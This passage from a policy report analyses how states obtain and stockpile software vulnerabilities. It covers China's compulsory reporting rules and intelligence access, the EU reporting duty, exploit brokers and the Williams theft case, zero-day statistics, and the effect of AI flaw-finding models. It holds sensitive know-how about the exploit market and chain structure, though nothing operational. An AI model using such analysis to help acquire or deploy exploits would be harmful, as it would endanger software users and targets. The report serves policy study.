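The provider submits its report to MIIT's sharing platform, known as the NVDB. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use the site, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time, which limits what outsiders know about it. Cary obtained a copy of the submission form, as he explained in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*. On the form, the provider describes how to trigger the flaw and can upload code that demonstrates it. That code could save an offensive team some of the work of writing an exploit.

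Under Article 7, MIIT's platform passes relevant information to a notification centre at the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. In the translation this happens "simultaneously", while Cary and Del Rosso write only that it happens at some point after the report arrives. The Ministry of Public Security hacks targets inside China, so it might have its own uses for a flaw.

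CNCERT/CC runs an older database, the CNVD, and sends information from it to a group of partner organisations. Most of these partners are supposed to build the information into security products. Cary and Del Rosso found three on the list with links to hacking:

- the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, which experts say has spent twenty years getting early access to flaws
- Beijing Topsec, a contractor for the Chinese military that has been connected to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer
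- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches attack and defence, at a university with ties to military hacking campaigns

The MSS also receives flaws more directly through another database, the CNNVD, which its 13th Bureau oversees. Article 10 encourages people who find flaws to report them there, among other places. Private companies that join the CNNVD as supporting members must supply it with flaws. Those in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Membership grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements and calculated that members employ at least 1,190 researchers and send the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These totals assume that every company meets its quota, and Cary and Del Rosso could not count the flaws actually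 submitted.

Cary and Del Rosso found 103 companies on membership lists for the databases run by MIIT, the industry ministry, and 48 of them also support the database run by the MSS, the intelligence service. The law requires these 48 companies to report flaws to MIIT and their membership requires them to report to the MSS, so both agencies could receive the same flaw.

### What is known about offensive use

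Documents show most of the route by which a company's report could reach the MSS. The regulation requires MIIT to share reports with CNCERT/CC, the CNVD's charter provides for distribution to partners, and the MSS office is on the list of partners. The documents don't show how much technical detail is passed on at each step, or how often a partner receives it before the patch comes out. No public document traces a particular flaw from a company's compulsory report to a Chinese hacking operation.

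Cary and Del Rosso infer that state hackers exploit the reported flaws. They argue that organisations with offensive missions would be negligent not to use reports they can read to equip their hackers. The Record's introduction to the interview with Cary goes further and treats the exploitation as established.

The inference is reasonable, partly because of events before 2021. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates in the MSS database and concluded that the ministry was probably holding back serious flaws while its hackers used them. The MSS later wiped historical data from the site. In the interview, Cary also recalled an MIT Technology Review report that the government had picked up an exploit from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, within a day and used it against Uyghurs. Both cases show that Chinese services will use flaws that reach them through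 channels with another stated purpose. Neither involved reports under the RMSV, which came later.

The main evidence from after the rules took effect comes from Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and said this was "likely" a result of the RMSV. But the report covered less than a year under the new rules, as Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge, and Chinese hacking was also changing in other ways. Duo cites research by the security firm Mandiant, which had tracked at least 244 sets of Chinese hackers over five years and found only 36 active groups in 2021. Mandiant took this as a sign that fewer, more professional teams were doing the hacking. Such teams might use more zero-days whether or not they got them through the RMSV.

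An offensive unit would have little time to use many of these flaws before they are patched. Cary and Del Rosso cite a Mandiant figure of nine days, on average, between the report of a flaw and its patch in 2018 and 2019. If a maker told MIIT on the second day, that would leave about a week. Cary and Del Rosso argue that collecting reports does little for defence when the gap is this short, which makes them suspicious of China's motives. The gap probably limits attackers less than defenders, since an attacker may need only one afternoon inside one network and can keep attacking machines whose owners are slow to install the patch.

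### Why did industrial flaws disappear from view?

Cary and Del Rosso also looked at the CNVD's section on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, power stations and waterworks. That section published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, and ten in 2022. They attribute the fall to the new rules. They suggest that the database couldn't publish a flaw until a patch existed, and that manufacturers may not have written patches because MIIT never told them about the flaws.

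Sources disagree about when the drop began, and one of the dates doesn't fit this explanation. In The Record, Cary placed the drop in the summer and autumn of 2021, which fits the rules fairly well. But B2B Cyber Security, a trade publication summarising the same study, dates it to May 2021, with 40 to 80 or more flaws a month before and one to ten afterwards. May was about two months before the government published the final rules and four months before they took effect, so if that date is right, the legal duty to report can't have started the drop.

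The operators of the government database may have known that a reporting requirement was coming and changed their practice early. The ministry had put out a draft for comment in June 2019, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) records, and Scott and colleagues note that a reporting requirement was publicly known by 2020. If the operators did act early, the fall would be an effect of the policy rather than of the duty itself.

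A simpler possibility is that reports moved to MIIT's own database for industrial flaws. The CNVD's managers could also have decided that flaws in power stations were too sensitive to publish. Either change would empty the public list even if makers received every report and fixed every flaw.

An unnamed foreign company's experience supports the more worrying explanation. The company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was submitting flaws in its own products to MIIT's industrial database but received no reports in return about flaws other people had found. It had also seen a large drop in reports from China. This is only one company, but evidence of this kind could show whether the state was receiving reports and not passing them on. The published counts can't, because they look the same whether MIIT withheld the reports or the database merely stopped publishing them.

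### Did Chinese researchers stop helping foreign companies?

Scott and colleagues tried to measure the effect on research more directly. Software companies often credit whoever reported a flaw when they patch it. The team collected these credits from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5 and identified which went to Chinese organisations. They then looked for changes at three dates: July 2020, when the reporting requirement first appeared in public; July 2021, when the government published the rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

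Apple and VMware showed no significant change at those dates, and F5 had no identifiable Chinese credits. But Microsoft's credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. Scott and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without a break that month, based on earlier Chinese credits and on credits to everyone else. The model predicted about 27 Chinese credits a month, and the actual average was about 11. The estimated drop was 61 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 86 percent.

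The model can show that something changed in July 2020 but not why, so Scott and colleagues broke the figures down by company. Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security firm, had earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before the change and only 11 afterwards. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign companies. Tencent's credits largely stopped some months after Qihoo's, and those of Baidu and Alibaba had largely stopped around early 2019. Scott and colleagues concluded that the American listing explains most of the fall better than the Chinese rules do.

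Part of the fall in Chinese credits may be a change in labelling, since credits with no named organisation or country rose by about as much. Qihoo may have asked for anonymity, or Microsoft may have been publishing a backlog of flaws that Qihoo reported before the listing.

Chinese credits at Red Hat, which distributes free software to businesses, also dropped steeply in April 2017, years before anyone knew about the rules. Qihoo again accounted for most of the drop, and nobody has found a clear cause. The credits started to recover in August 2020, just after the reporting requirement became public.

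The study doesn't show that the RMSV cut off Chinese research, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of that, nor does it show that the rules were harmless. Microsoft's monthly average covers about 20 months, only around six of them after the rules took effect, and many of the flaws credited in those six months would have been reported earlier. Data from a longer period might give a different answer.

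### The case that the rules are defensive

China's stated aim is to get flaws fixed. Article 1 refers to preventing network security risks. Article 7 covers patching promptly and helping users protect themselves, and encourages companies to pay outsiders who report flaws. Some of the reporting system fits this aim. MIIT's database for mobile apps has a team that helps companies repair their software, and many Chinese companies have had poor security.

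Cary and Del Rosso, who are generally critical of the system, concede that it could give China a defensive advantage. If Chinese security companies can read incoming reports, they can write rules to detect an attack before a patch exists. American firms mostly have to wait until a flaw is public or until they catch someone exploiting it against a customer. It is unknown whether Chinese firms can read all the reports.

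The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* said in 2021 that the rules "create space for opportunistic offensive action", but did not treat that as their only purpose. This seems about right. The same report can help one office write a warning and another break into a ministry, and the RMSV puts no barrier between them. Chinese officials may not see much conflict between the two uses. In 2017, Qihoo's chief executive called flaws "important strategic resources" that should stay in China, and the police ministry barred Chinese researchers from foreign hacking contests.

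Foreign companies have to decide how far to cooperate. A few appear on the member list of MIIT's industrial database. Cary told The Record that he would be astounded if Microsoft took part without a workaround, though he had no inside knowledge. Microsoft and Apple may be too important to China's economy for regulators to push them very hard.

### When a Chinese model finds the flaws

Suppose a Chinese AI company builds a model as good at finding flaws as Mythos, and runs it on the free software that most of the internet depends on. The RMSV doesn't mention AI, so its ordinary rules would apply. The company would have to report flaws in its own products within two days. Reporting flaws in other people's products is normally voluntary, but the upstream clause would make it mandatory for many of them, because an AI company's products contain a lot of free software and any flaw the model found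 there could also affect those products.

The company could tell foreign makers about flaws in their products, but it couldn't share unpatched flaws with a foreign security firm, a foreign government or a rival AI lab. A joint scanning effort with Gold Eagle would be illegal if it involved exchanging unpatched flaws, except where the American participant made the affected product.

The state would therefore receive early reports of much of what the model found, without owning the model. An American agency might not count unchecked results as discoveries. A Chinese company would find that harder to do, because Article 7 requires the provider to verify a flaw *after* discovering it, which suggests that the two-day reporting period can begin before anyone has confirmed the result. If the model found ten thousand suspected flaws, the company could have to report them all within two days.

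It's doubtful that MIIT could handle a flood of reports. Scott and colleagues questioned whether it could cope even with the reports human researchers produce. The ministry does have some automation. In 2019, one of the institutes that now oversee its platform hired a company to build a system for checking and scoring flaws automatically. But so many reports might still overwhelm the people who write patches, while an offensive team could search them for the few flaws it wanted.

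The rules still apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, include them among China's current requirements. The parent statute was amended in October 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the amended version. But there is no public case of MIIT applying the RMSV to a flaw that an AI model found, and no known guidance on how it would.

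There is better evidence that China wants the capability. In 2017 it launched contests for software that could find, exploit and patch flaws on its own. Qihoo's chief executive called the technology an "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that lets a weaker side beat a stronger one. In June 2026 Federal News Network published an opinion piece by an executive at Xint, which sells flaw-finding tools. The piece cites a May report by Google's threat researchers that groups linked to China were pursuing AI for this purpose and that Chinese state-linked operators were experimenting with it. It also quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC as saying that "China's own Mythos will definitely emerge". The reported experiments are far from a working equivalent of Mythos, and Xint benefits when readers worry about a race.

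If such a model does appear, the RMSV could affect how Beijing sees a halt. Chinese services would probably receive reports of flaws from every company that used the model, and they would lose some of those reports if training stopped. But they already receive many reports from human researchers, which a halt wouldn't affect, and they might accept a halt that held back American models more than Chinese ones. The rules alone aren't enough to predict which consideration would matter more.

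### Europe's narrower duty

The European Union now requires reporting too. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a designated national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

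The first deadline is shorter than China's, but far fewer flaws qualify. A company has to report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has already exploited it in someone's system without permission. If a model found 10,000 flaws in a European company's products and nobody had exploited any of them, the company wouldn't have to report any, while a Chinese provider might have to report them all.

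European governments will still learn about some flaws before a patch exists, and a national team could in principle pass one to colleagues in intelligence. The opportunity is smaller than in China because at least one attacker is already using the flaw and the maker knows about it.

The European duty may threaten an intelligence agency's stockpile of zero-days more than it adds to it. A maker that finds an intruder using a zero-day in its product has a day to send the warning, and it often can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal or a spy, or which country the spy works for. An agency could therefore lose a flaw soon after someone notices it in use, even if the agency belongs to an EU member state.

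## How do governments buy exploits, and who depends on the trade?

An agency that loses a zero-day can search for a replacement or buy one. Researchers working alone or in small firms find many of the flaws on sale. They can sell to a broker, who finds a customer and takes a cut, or to a contractor, which also employs its own researchers and turns exploits into reliable tools for an agency's operators. By the time an exploit reaches an agency, the agency and the researcher who found the flaw may not know each other's identity.

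Most sales leave no public record. The best exception is the case of Peter Williams, who ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. He stole some of the exploits and sold them to a Russian broker, and court papers describe his contracts in unusual detail.

### What the buyer gets

The cheapest product is usually just a description of a flaw, perhaps with some code that makes the program crash. The buyer still has to write the exploit. A finished exploit costs more. One exploit is often not enough to break into a modern phone, so sellers combine several into a chain.

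*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the annual review of zero-days by Google's threat researchers, describes a typical chain that attacked Android phones through the Chrome browser. The first flaw was in the part of Chrome that processes web pages. The second, in a Qualcomm graphics library, let the attacker into another Chrome process. The third was in the phone's graphics driver. If a maker patches any of these flaws, the chain stops working until the seller replaces that flaw with another.

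The flaws in an exploit chain don't all have to be zero-days. A chain that Google collected in late 2025 broke into SonicWall remote-access devices using two flaws that SonicWall had already patched and one that it hadn't. A single flaw can also be enough if it is in the right place. One flaw in a Samsung image library gave attackers all the pictures and videos on a phone.

Some customers buy access as a service. A commercial surveillance vendor, such as Intellexa, supplies the exploits and spyware together, and the customer chooses the targets. A police force with no hackers of its own can use such a product without learning which flaw it relies on.

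### The Williams case

Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant. In April 2022 he created an email account under the name "John Taylor" and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied files from that network to a portable drive, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent them to the broker.

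He took at least eight items in about three years. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* calls them "cyber-exploit components", while the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) calls them zero-day exploits. The difference matters for judging the prices, because a component may be only one part of an exploit chain.

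In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. Williams had become general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the investigation, which concluded that nobody had broken into the network. In June 2025 he signed another contract, days before meeting FBI agents to discuss the theft. He confessed in August when the agents showed him their evidence.

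A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. The same day, OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) added Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies to the US sanctions list. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that the court later ordered Williams to pay $10 million in restitution. Neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop.

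### Why payment comes in stages

The seller of an exploit has to prove that it works without giving it away, and the buyer risks a patch making it worthless the next day. Williams's contracts addressed the buyer's risk by splitting the price. Operation Zero generally paid a first sum once it had verified the code and promised more if the code kept working. In one contract, Williams also agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Support can mean adjusting an exploit after a software update or finding a way around a patch.

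His last contract was for $500,000, of which $300,000 was due first and the rest in two payments of $100,000. Suppose each later payment depended on the exploit still working, and let $q$ be the chance that it survives from one payment date to the next. The expected payment is then

$$300{,}000 + 100{,}000q + 100{,}000q^2$$

The contract is worth an average of $471,000 to the seller if $q$ is 0.9, and $375,000 if $q$ is 0.5. The seller therefore bears part of the risk that someone else finds the flaw, and has a financial reason to make sure nobody discloses it.

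Exclusivity also normally raises the price, because a seller who promises to supply only one customer gives up the income from others. In return, fewer people use the exploit, so it is less likely to be noticed. Trenchant offered a looser kind of exclusivity by selling only to the United States and selected allies.

Buyers can't easily check whether a seller keeps such a promise, and Williams had little control over what his own buyer did. He noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. The Treasury found that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Operation Zero, Zelenyuk's company, had advertised that it would sell only to customers outside NATO, according to *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*, a Treasury announcement reposted by digicat. That restriction would have done little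 to protect Trenchant's customers, who were the likely targets.

### How a contract can keep a flaw out of review

A seller may also forbid the buyer to disclose the flaw. In the United States, that restriction can exempt the purchase from review by the equities board, because the board's rules exclude flaws covered by agreements with partners.

A seller may have purely commercial reasons to oppose disclosure. If an agency had bought Williams's last exploit legally and then disclosed the flaw before the later payments fell due, the seller could have lost $200,000. A firm with five customers for the same exploit would lose income from all of them. An agency could offer to cover those losses in exchange for the right to disclose, but then the flaws with many buyers, which are the most worth disclosing, would also be the most expensive to disclose.

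No published set of American contracts shows how common such terms are. The Williams papers are good evidence for staged payment, but they come from a thief's dealings with a Russian broker, so they can't show what terms the NSA agrees to.

### Prices offered and prices paid

The best-known figure for American spending dates from 2013, when the Washington Post reported, from the secret budget that Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had set aside about $25 million that year to buy vulnerabilities from private companies. At $500,000 each, roughly the average of Williams's contracts, that would pay for 50 exploits. The figure is not a reliable guide to current American spending, because prices have changed since 2013 and it excludes other agencies and any exploits that contractors supplied under broader contracts.

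Brokers advertise much larger payments. Zerodium, an American broker, offered up to $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015 and $2 million in 2019. In September 2023 Operation Zero raised its top reward for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Eight 0-days worth $35 million sold to Russia by US insiders*.

These are offers, and nobody outside the trade knows how often a broker pays the maximum. A high advertised price attracts researchers and free publicity, and the broker can reserve it for a perfect exploit chain that no one delivers. Williams's contracts were for much smaller sums. The first, in 2022, was for about $240,000. In December 2023, three months after Operation Zero advertised $20 million, he signed one for $2 million. The court papers describe that sum as consistent with a bounty the broker had advertised in September, so it was probably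 the listed price for a less valuable item on the same list.

Even a signed contract can overstate the price. Williams's contracts promised him more than $4 million in all, and he received about $1.3 million.

Trenchant's legitimate sales were apparently worth far more than Williams was promised for the stolen tools. He told the FBI that two of the eight tools alone represented a loss of about $35 million to the company. If he was right, his contracts promised him about a ninth of that sum for all eight. A thief has little bargaining power, and a contractor can sell one tool to several allied agencies and charge for years of support. The $35 million is Williams's own estimate, though, and the company's evidence about its losses is sealed.

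### Who used the zero-days that Google counted?

Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. For the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

Google could link only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of user. Surveillance vendors definitely or probably accounted for 18 of the 42, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. That is 43 percent of the attributed flaws and 20 percent of the total. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* gives 15 for the vendors and 12 for states because it counts only the firm attributions.

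Governments are the main customers for commercial spyware, and Google counts an exploit under the vendor even when a customer used it. The vendors' lead therefore doesn't mean that governments are using fewer zero-days. The shift is better evidence that more governments can now buy exploits that only a few could once develop.

Google's count is also skewed towards exploits that are easier to catch, such as those from vendors, which sell to many customers, some of them careless, and target phones that researchers watch closely. A flaw that an agency uses twice a year against well-chosen targets may never appear in the count. The number of flaws also differs from the number of operations, since some of the phone exploit chains in the 2025 data used three or more flaws.

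Google attributed at least ten zero-days to groups linked to China, twice as many as in 2024, and none to North Korea, down from five. The Chinese groups concentrated on routers and security devices at the edge of company networks, where defenders have few ways to detect intruders. In one campaign, Chinese hackers using malware called BRICKSTORM stole intellectual property from technology companies. Charrier and colleagues think it may have included source code that would help the hackers find new flaws, which would let them add to their stock of exploits without buying them.

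### American contractors and Chinese contests

*Crash (exploit) and burn*, an Atlantic Council study (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), is the fullest comparison of American and Chinese exploit suppliers. The study found that American agencies favour large contractors and put great weight on stealth, accuracy and trust. A small firm with a good exploit often has to sell through a middleman with the right government connections, which adds to the price, and the firm may wait a long time for its next contract.

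China buys exploits in a more decentralised way, with shorter contracts, and gives more work to private hacking companies. Its hackers also keep using exploits after a patch is released, so they get more from each one. An agency that pays a company for each inbox it breaks into doesn't need its own stockpile of exploits. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of one such company, i-Soon, and alleged that it had billed Chinese security agencies $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox.

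China can also get exploits through domestic hacking contests. Winners receive prize money and public credit, and the state gets a working exploit without negotiating for it. According to DeSombre Bernsen, China has been steering the East Asian market toward supplying its military and intelligence services since 2016. Compulsory reporting also gives the state flaws it doesn't have to buy.

If American exploits are quieter and more reliable, which is hard to measure, fewer of them might serve as well. But the American system still depends on private companies to keep its exploits safe. In March 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described an iPhone attack kit with five full exploit chains and 23 exploits. Franceschi-Bicchierai's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (2026) recounts TechCrunch's report that L3Harris had probably designed the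 kit for Western spies, and that Russian government hackers and Chinese criminals had both ended up using it. L3Harris's role is unconfirmed and how the kit spread is unclear, though Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) relays the researchers' view that its spread points to a market in second-hand exploits.

DeSombre Bernsen's study has encouraged calls for the United States to build up its suppliers, and Uren (2025) reads it as support for doing so in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*. Some of DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees run companies that sell offensive tools and would profit from such a policy, but they also know the market better than almost anyone else who will talk about it. In October 2025 thirty experts from government, industry, universities and venture capital met at Dartmouth to discuss the same problem. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, in *From Chaos to Capability*,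 concluded that the government wants more private help with offensive work but has no coherent public framework for it.

### Has AI changed the market yet?

There is no good public evidence from 2026 that AI has changed what exploits cost, how many governments want to buy, or how brokers do business. Google's count stops at the end of 2025, before the release of Mythos, and Williams signed his last contract in June 2025. Charrier and colleagues forecast that AI would speed up the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits during 2026.

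AI could raise or lower exploit prices. If models can produce working exploits cheaply, sellers will have more to offer, and ordinary exploits should get cheaper. But makers can use the same models to find and fix the easy flaws in their own products. The remaining flaws could then become scarcer and more expensive, especially in phones, where attackers already need longer exploit chains. Faster patching would also lower $q$ in the contract above, so sellers might insist on more of the money up front.

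Signed contracts for similar exploits from before and after the spring of 2026 would be better evidence than list prices, as would a contractor's accounts showing what it spends on researchers and on computing. A rise in list prices wouldn't settle the question, because Operation Zero's hundredfold increase came in 2023, when no AI model could have caused it.

### Which suppliers would gain from a halt?

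Stopping all use of AI to find flaws would require a ban on using existing models for it, and would help people who find flaws by hand. A small firm with three exceptional researchers could still charge millions because its skills would stay scarce. Surveillance vendors would probably gain too. Their existing exploits would last longer if software makers found fewer flaws, and their customers would have no cheap model to use instead. The biggest losers would be contractors that had rebuilt their business around AI and AI companies that hoped to sell flaw discovery to governments.

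Halting only training would have a smaller and less even effect, because suppliers could keep using the models they had. An established contractor with access to a restricted model would keep its lead over a small firm without one. Brokers like Operation Zero might do well under either rule. Operation Zero is already under American sanctions and would have little reason to respect a ban that its law-abiding competitors would have to follow.

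None of these suppliers has publicly taken a side on a halt. Their customers have their own interest in the question, because an agency that can find flaws with a model needs fewer outside companies, and so relies on fewer people in Williams's position. If a halt prevented the agency from using a model this way, it would have to go back to buying from outside companies. The agency would also have to guard the model, though, since someone who stole it could get far more than eight exploits.

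## How long does a secret flaw last once AI is searching for it too?

Makers patch flaws, rewrite code and retire products, so an agency has to keep adding flaws to its stockpile to keep it the same size. The size depends on how many flaws the agency adds each year and how long each one lasts, and AI affects both. A secret flaw should last less time if more people can easily search the same code, but the agency can also search more easily for a replacement.

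### How big are the stockpiles?

No government publishes the size of its stockpile. The best-known estimate for the United States comes from Healey (2016), who worked with a class of graduate students. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, he estimated with "moderate confidence" that the stockpile was in the dozens. He found it hard to reach a total much above 50 or 60, whereas many experts had guessed hundreds or thousands.

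Healey's estimate rests on a series of guesses. He assumed that agencies had kept dozens of flaws a year before 2014, when the White House took control of the reviews, and fewer than ten a year after that. He also assumed that they used up about half the stock each year, that makers or other attackers found another quarter, and that an unused flaw had a half-life of about 12 months. The figure of fewer than ten relies heavily on a leak about a single year, probably 2015, in which the White House reportedly reviewed about 100 flaws and kept about two. For the earlier period, he used the NSA's leaked purchasing budget to estimate a range of 50 to 250 a year, the top of which is far more than dozens.

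Healey checked his estimate against an NSA catalogue that leaked in 2013. It listed 50 hacking capabilities, which is consistent with his total, but nobody outside the agency knows how much of its arsenal the catalogue covered. The estimate leaves out flaws in foreign products that Americans rarely use, flaws in military equipment, and exploits for flaws that are already public. The estimate is also ten years old, and policy may have changed since. Healey told Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

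Healey's estimate of "dozens" may be too low for another reason. The private research group that gave its records to Ablon and Bogart had collected more than 200 exploits, and the public still didn't know about more than half of the underlying flaws. That one group may therefore have held more live exploits than Healey attributed to the entire US government. Both figures could be right, since a supplier can hold flaws for several customers, but the gap between them makes the American total very hard to estimate. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for China or Russia.

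### Two studies from 2017

Ablon and Bogart's study is the main source for how long secret flaws last. Using 127 of the exploits in their data, they estimated that a flaw lasts an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stock. CyberScoop reports that the study put this share at 0.87 percent after 90 days and 40 percent after 14 years.

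No feature of a flaw predicted how long it would last. Severe flaws were not fixed faster than minor ones, The Intercept (2017) reported, nor were flaws in more widely available programs fixed faster than those in less available ones. That makes it hard for an agency to know which of the flaws it holds to use first.

Rediscovery accounts for only part of the loss, because software upgrades also made some exploits obsolete without anyone else finding the flaw. If rediscovery were the only cause, and happened at a steady 5.7 percent a year, a flaw would last about 17 years on average.

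The 6.9-year average did not match the experience of Logan Brown, who ran the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence. He told Motherboard that the average he had seen was closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

A few months later, Herr, Schneier and Morris published a much higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). They used the bug records of four widely used products to count how often two separate parties had reported the same flaw.

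| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 200 exploits held by one private group | 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, reported in Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL |
| Starting point | The group finds the flaw | Someone first reports the flaw to the maker |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else discloses the flaw publicly | A second party reports the same flaw to the maker |
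| End point | The end of a chosen period, such as a year | Roughly when the patch comes out |
| Rate | 5.7% after a year | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |

The samples contain different kinds of flaws. Software makers receive reports of everything outsiders notice, including flaws any competent researcher would find. The private group kept flaws good enough to build an exploit on, and about 60 percent of them were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. The four products Herr and colleagues studied are all open source, so anyone can read the code.

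The timing also differs. In the Chrome and Android records, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues point out that researchers watch each other, so when a well-known one finds a flaw in a component, others start looking there too. A flaw that a private group keeps secret doesn't draw other researchers in this way.

Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one. If a Russian service finds a flaw that the NSA is holding and also keeps it secret, neither study's method will detect the rediscovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of secrecy worry most about this case.

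Herr and colleagues corrected their paper, whose first version had counted some duplicate reports generated by Google's automatic testing system. Fixing this and similar errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. The researchers also removed a passage that applied their rates to the NSA's stockpile, because nobody outside government knows how the flaws agencies hold differ from others.

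### The arithmetic of a stockpile

If an agency adds $a$ flaws a year and each lasts $L$ years on average, its stockpile settles at

$$S = a \times L$$

If an agency adds ten flaws a year and they last 6.9 years on average, its stockpile will level off at 69. Only the 6.9 years comes from data; the other figures are illustrative. If the average life falls to one year, the stockpile will shrink to ten unless the agency adds more flaws, and keeping it at 69 would take 69 new flaws a year.

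The stock would take a while to shrink. If every flaw faces the same constant risk of loss, then one year after the change the agency would still have about 32 flaws, 25 of them from the old stock. But individual operations would become less reliable immediately. The chance that a flaw survives a six-month operation would fall from 93 percent to 61 percent, and the average life of a three-flaw exploit chain would fall from 2.3 years to four months.

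Now let AI reduce the cost of finding flaws as well. With a yearly budget $B$ and a cost $c$ for each flaw, the agency adds $B/c$ flaws a year, so

$$S = \frac{B \times L}{c}$$

If a flaw's average life is 6.9 times shorter and flaws cost a third as much to find, the stockpile falls from 69 flaws to 30. If they cost a twentieth as much to find, it grows to 200 instead. The stockpile shrinks only if the average life falls by a larger factor than the cost of finding a flaw.

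The same arithmetic shows that Healey's estimate depends heavily on how long flaws last. His half-life of 12 months corresponds to an average life of about 1.4 years. Suppose the United States kept 30 flaws a year from 2001 to 2013 and five a year for the next three years, and used up none of them. It would have ended with about 12 flaws under Healey's half-life, but about 126 if the average life were 6.9 years.

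Military planners also struggle to predict how long a flaw will last. RAND estimated that it would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, and attributed the wide range to uncertainty about how long flaws last and how complex the weapons are.

### What people counted in 2026

No public study seems to have repeated Ablon and Bogart's measurement since models became good at finding flaws. There are only counts of the flaws that defenders have found with AI, and an agency could have been keeping any of them secret.

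The largest effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let major software makers use Mythos on their own code before similar models became common. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the totals up to 22 May. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the claims with Anthropic's public list of disclosures (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Another security company, Chainguard, has collected AI findings since June through its Athena programme, which it described in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026).

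| What | Who counted | Found | Confirmed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners' own software, first month | The partners, relayed by Anthropic | Over 10,000 of high or critical severity | No total published | No total published |
| Firefox 150 | Mozilla, relayed by Anthropic | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| Open-source scan, to 22 May | Anthropic | 23,019, of which Mythos rated 6,202 high or critical | 1,587 of the 1,752 that people checked | 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to maintainers |
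| Glasswing findings, after about five months | Garrity, from Anthropic's figures | 26,153 | No separate total; 2,736 on the public list | 202 on the list; 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |
| Athena | Chainguard | Over 40,000 | No total published | Over 2,000 patches written |

Mythos's findings seem to be mostly real. About nine in ten of the flaws checked in the open-source scan proved real, and independent security firms did most of the checking. The severity ratings were less reliable. In Garrity's comparison, Anthropic's model rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent. Mythos also reported five flaws in curl, a common tool for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

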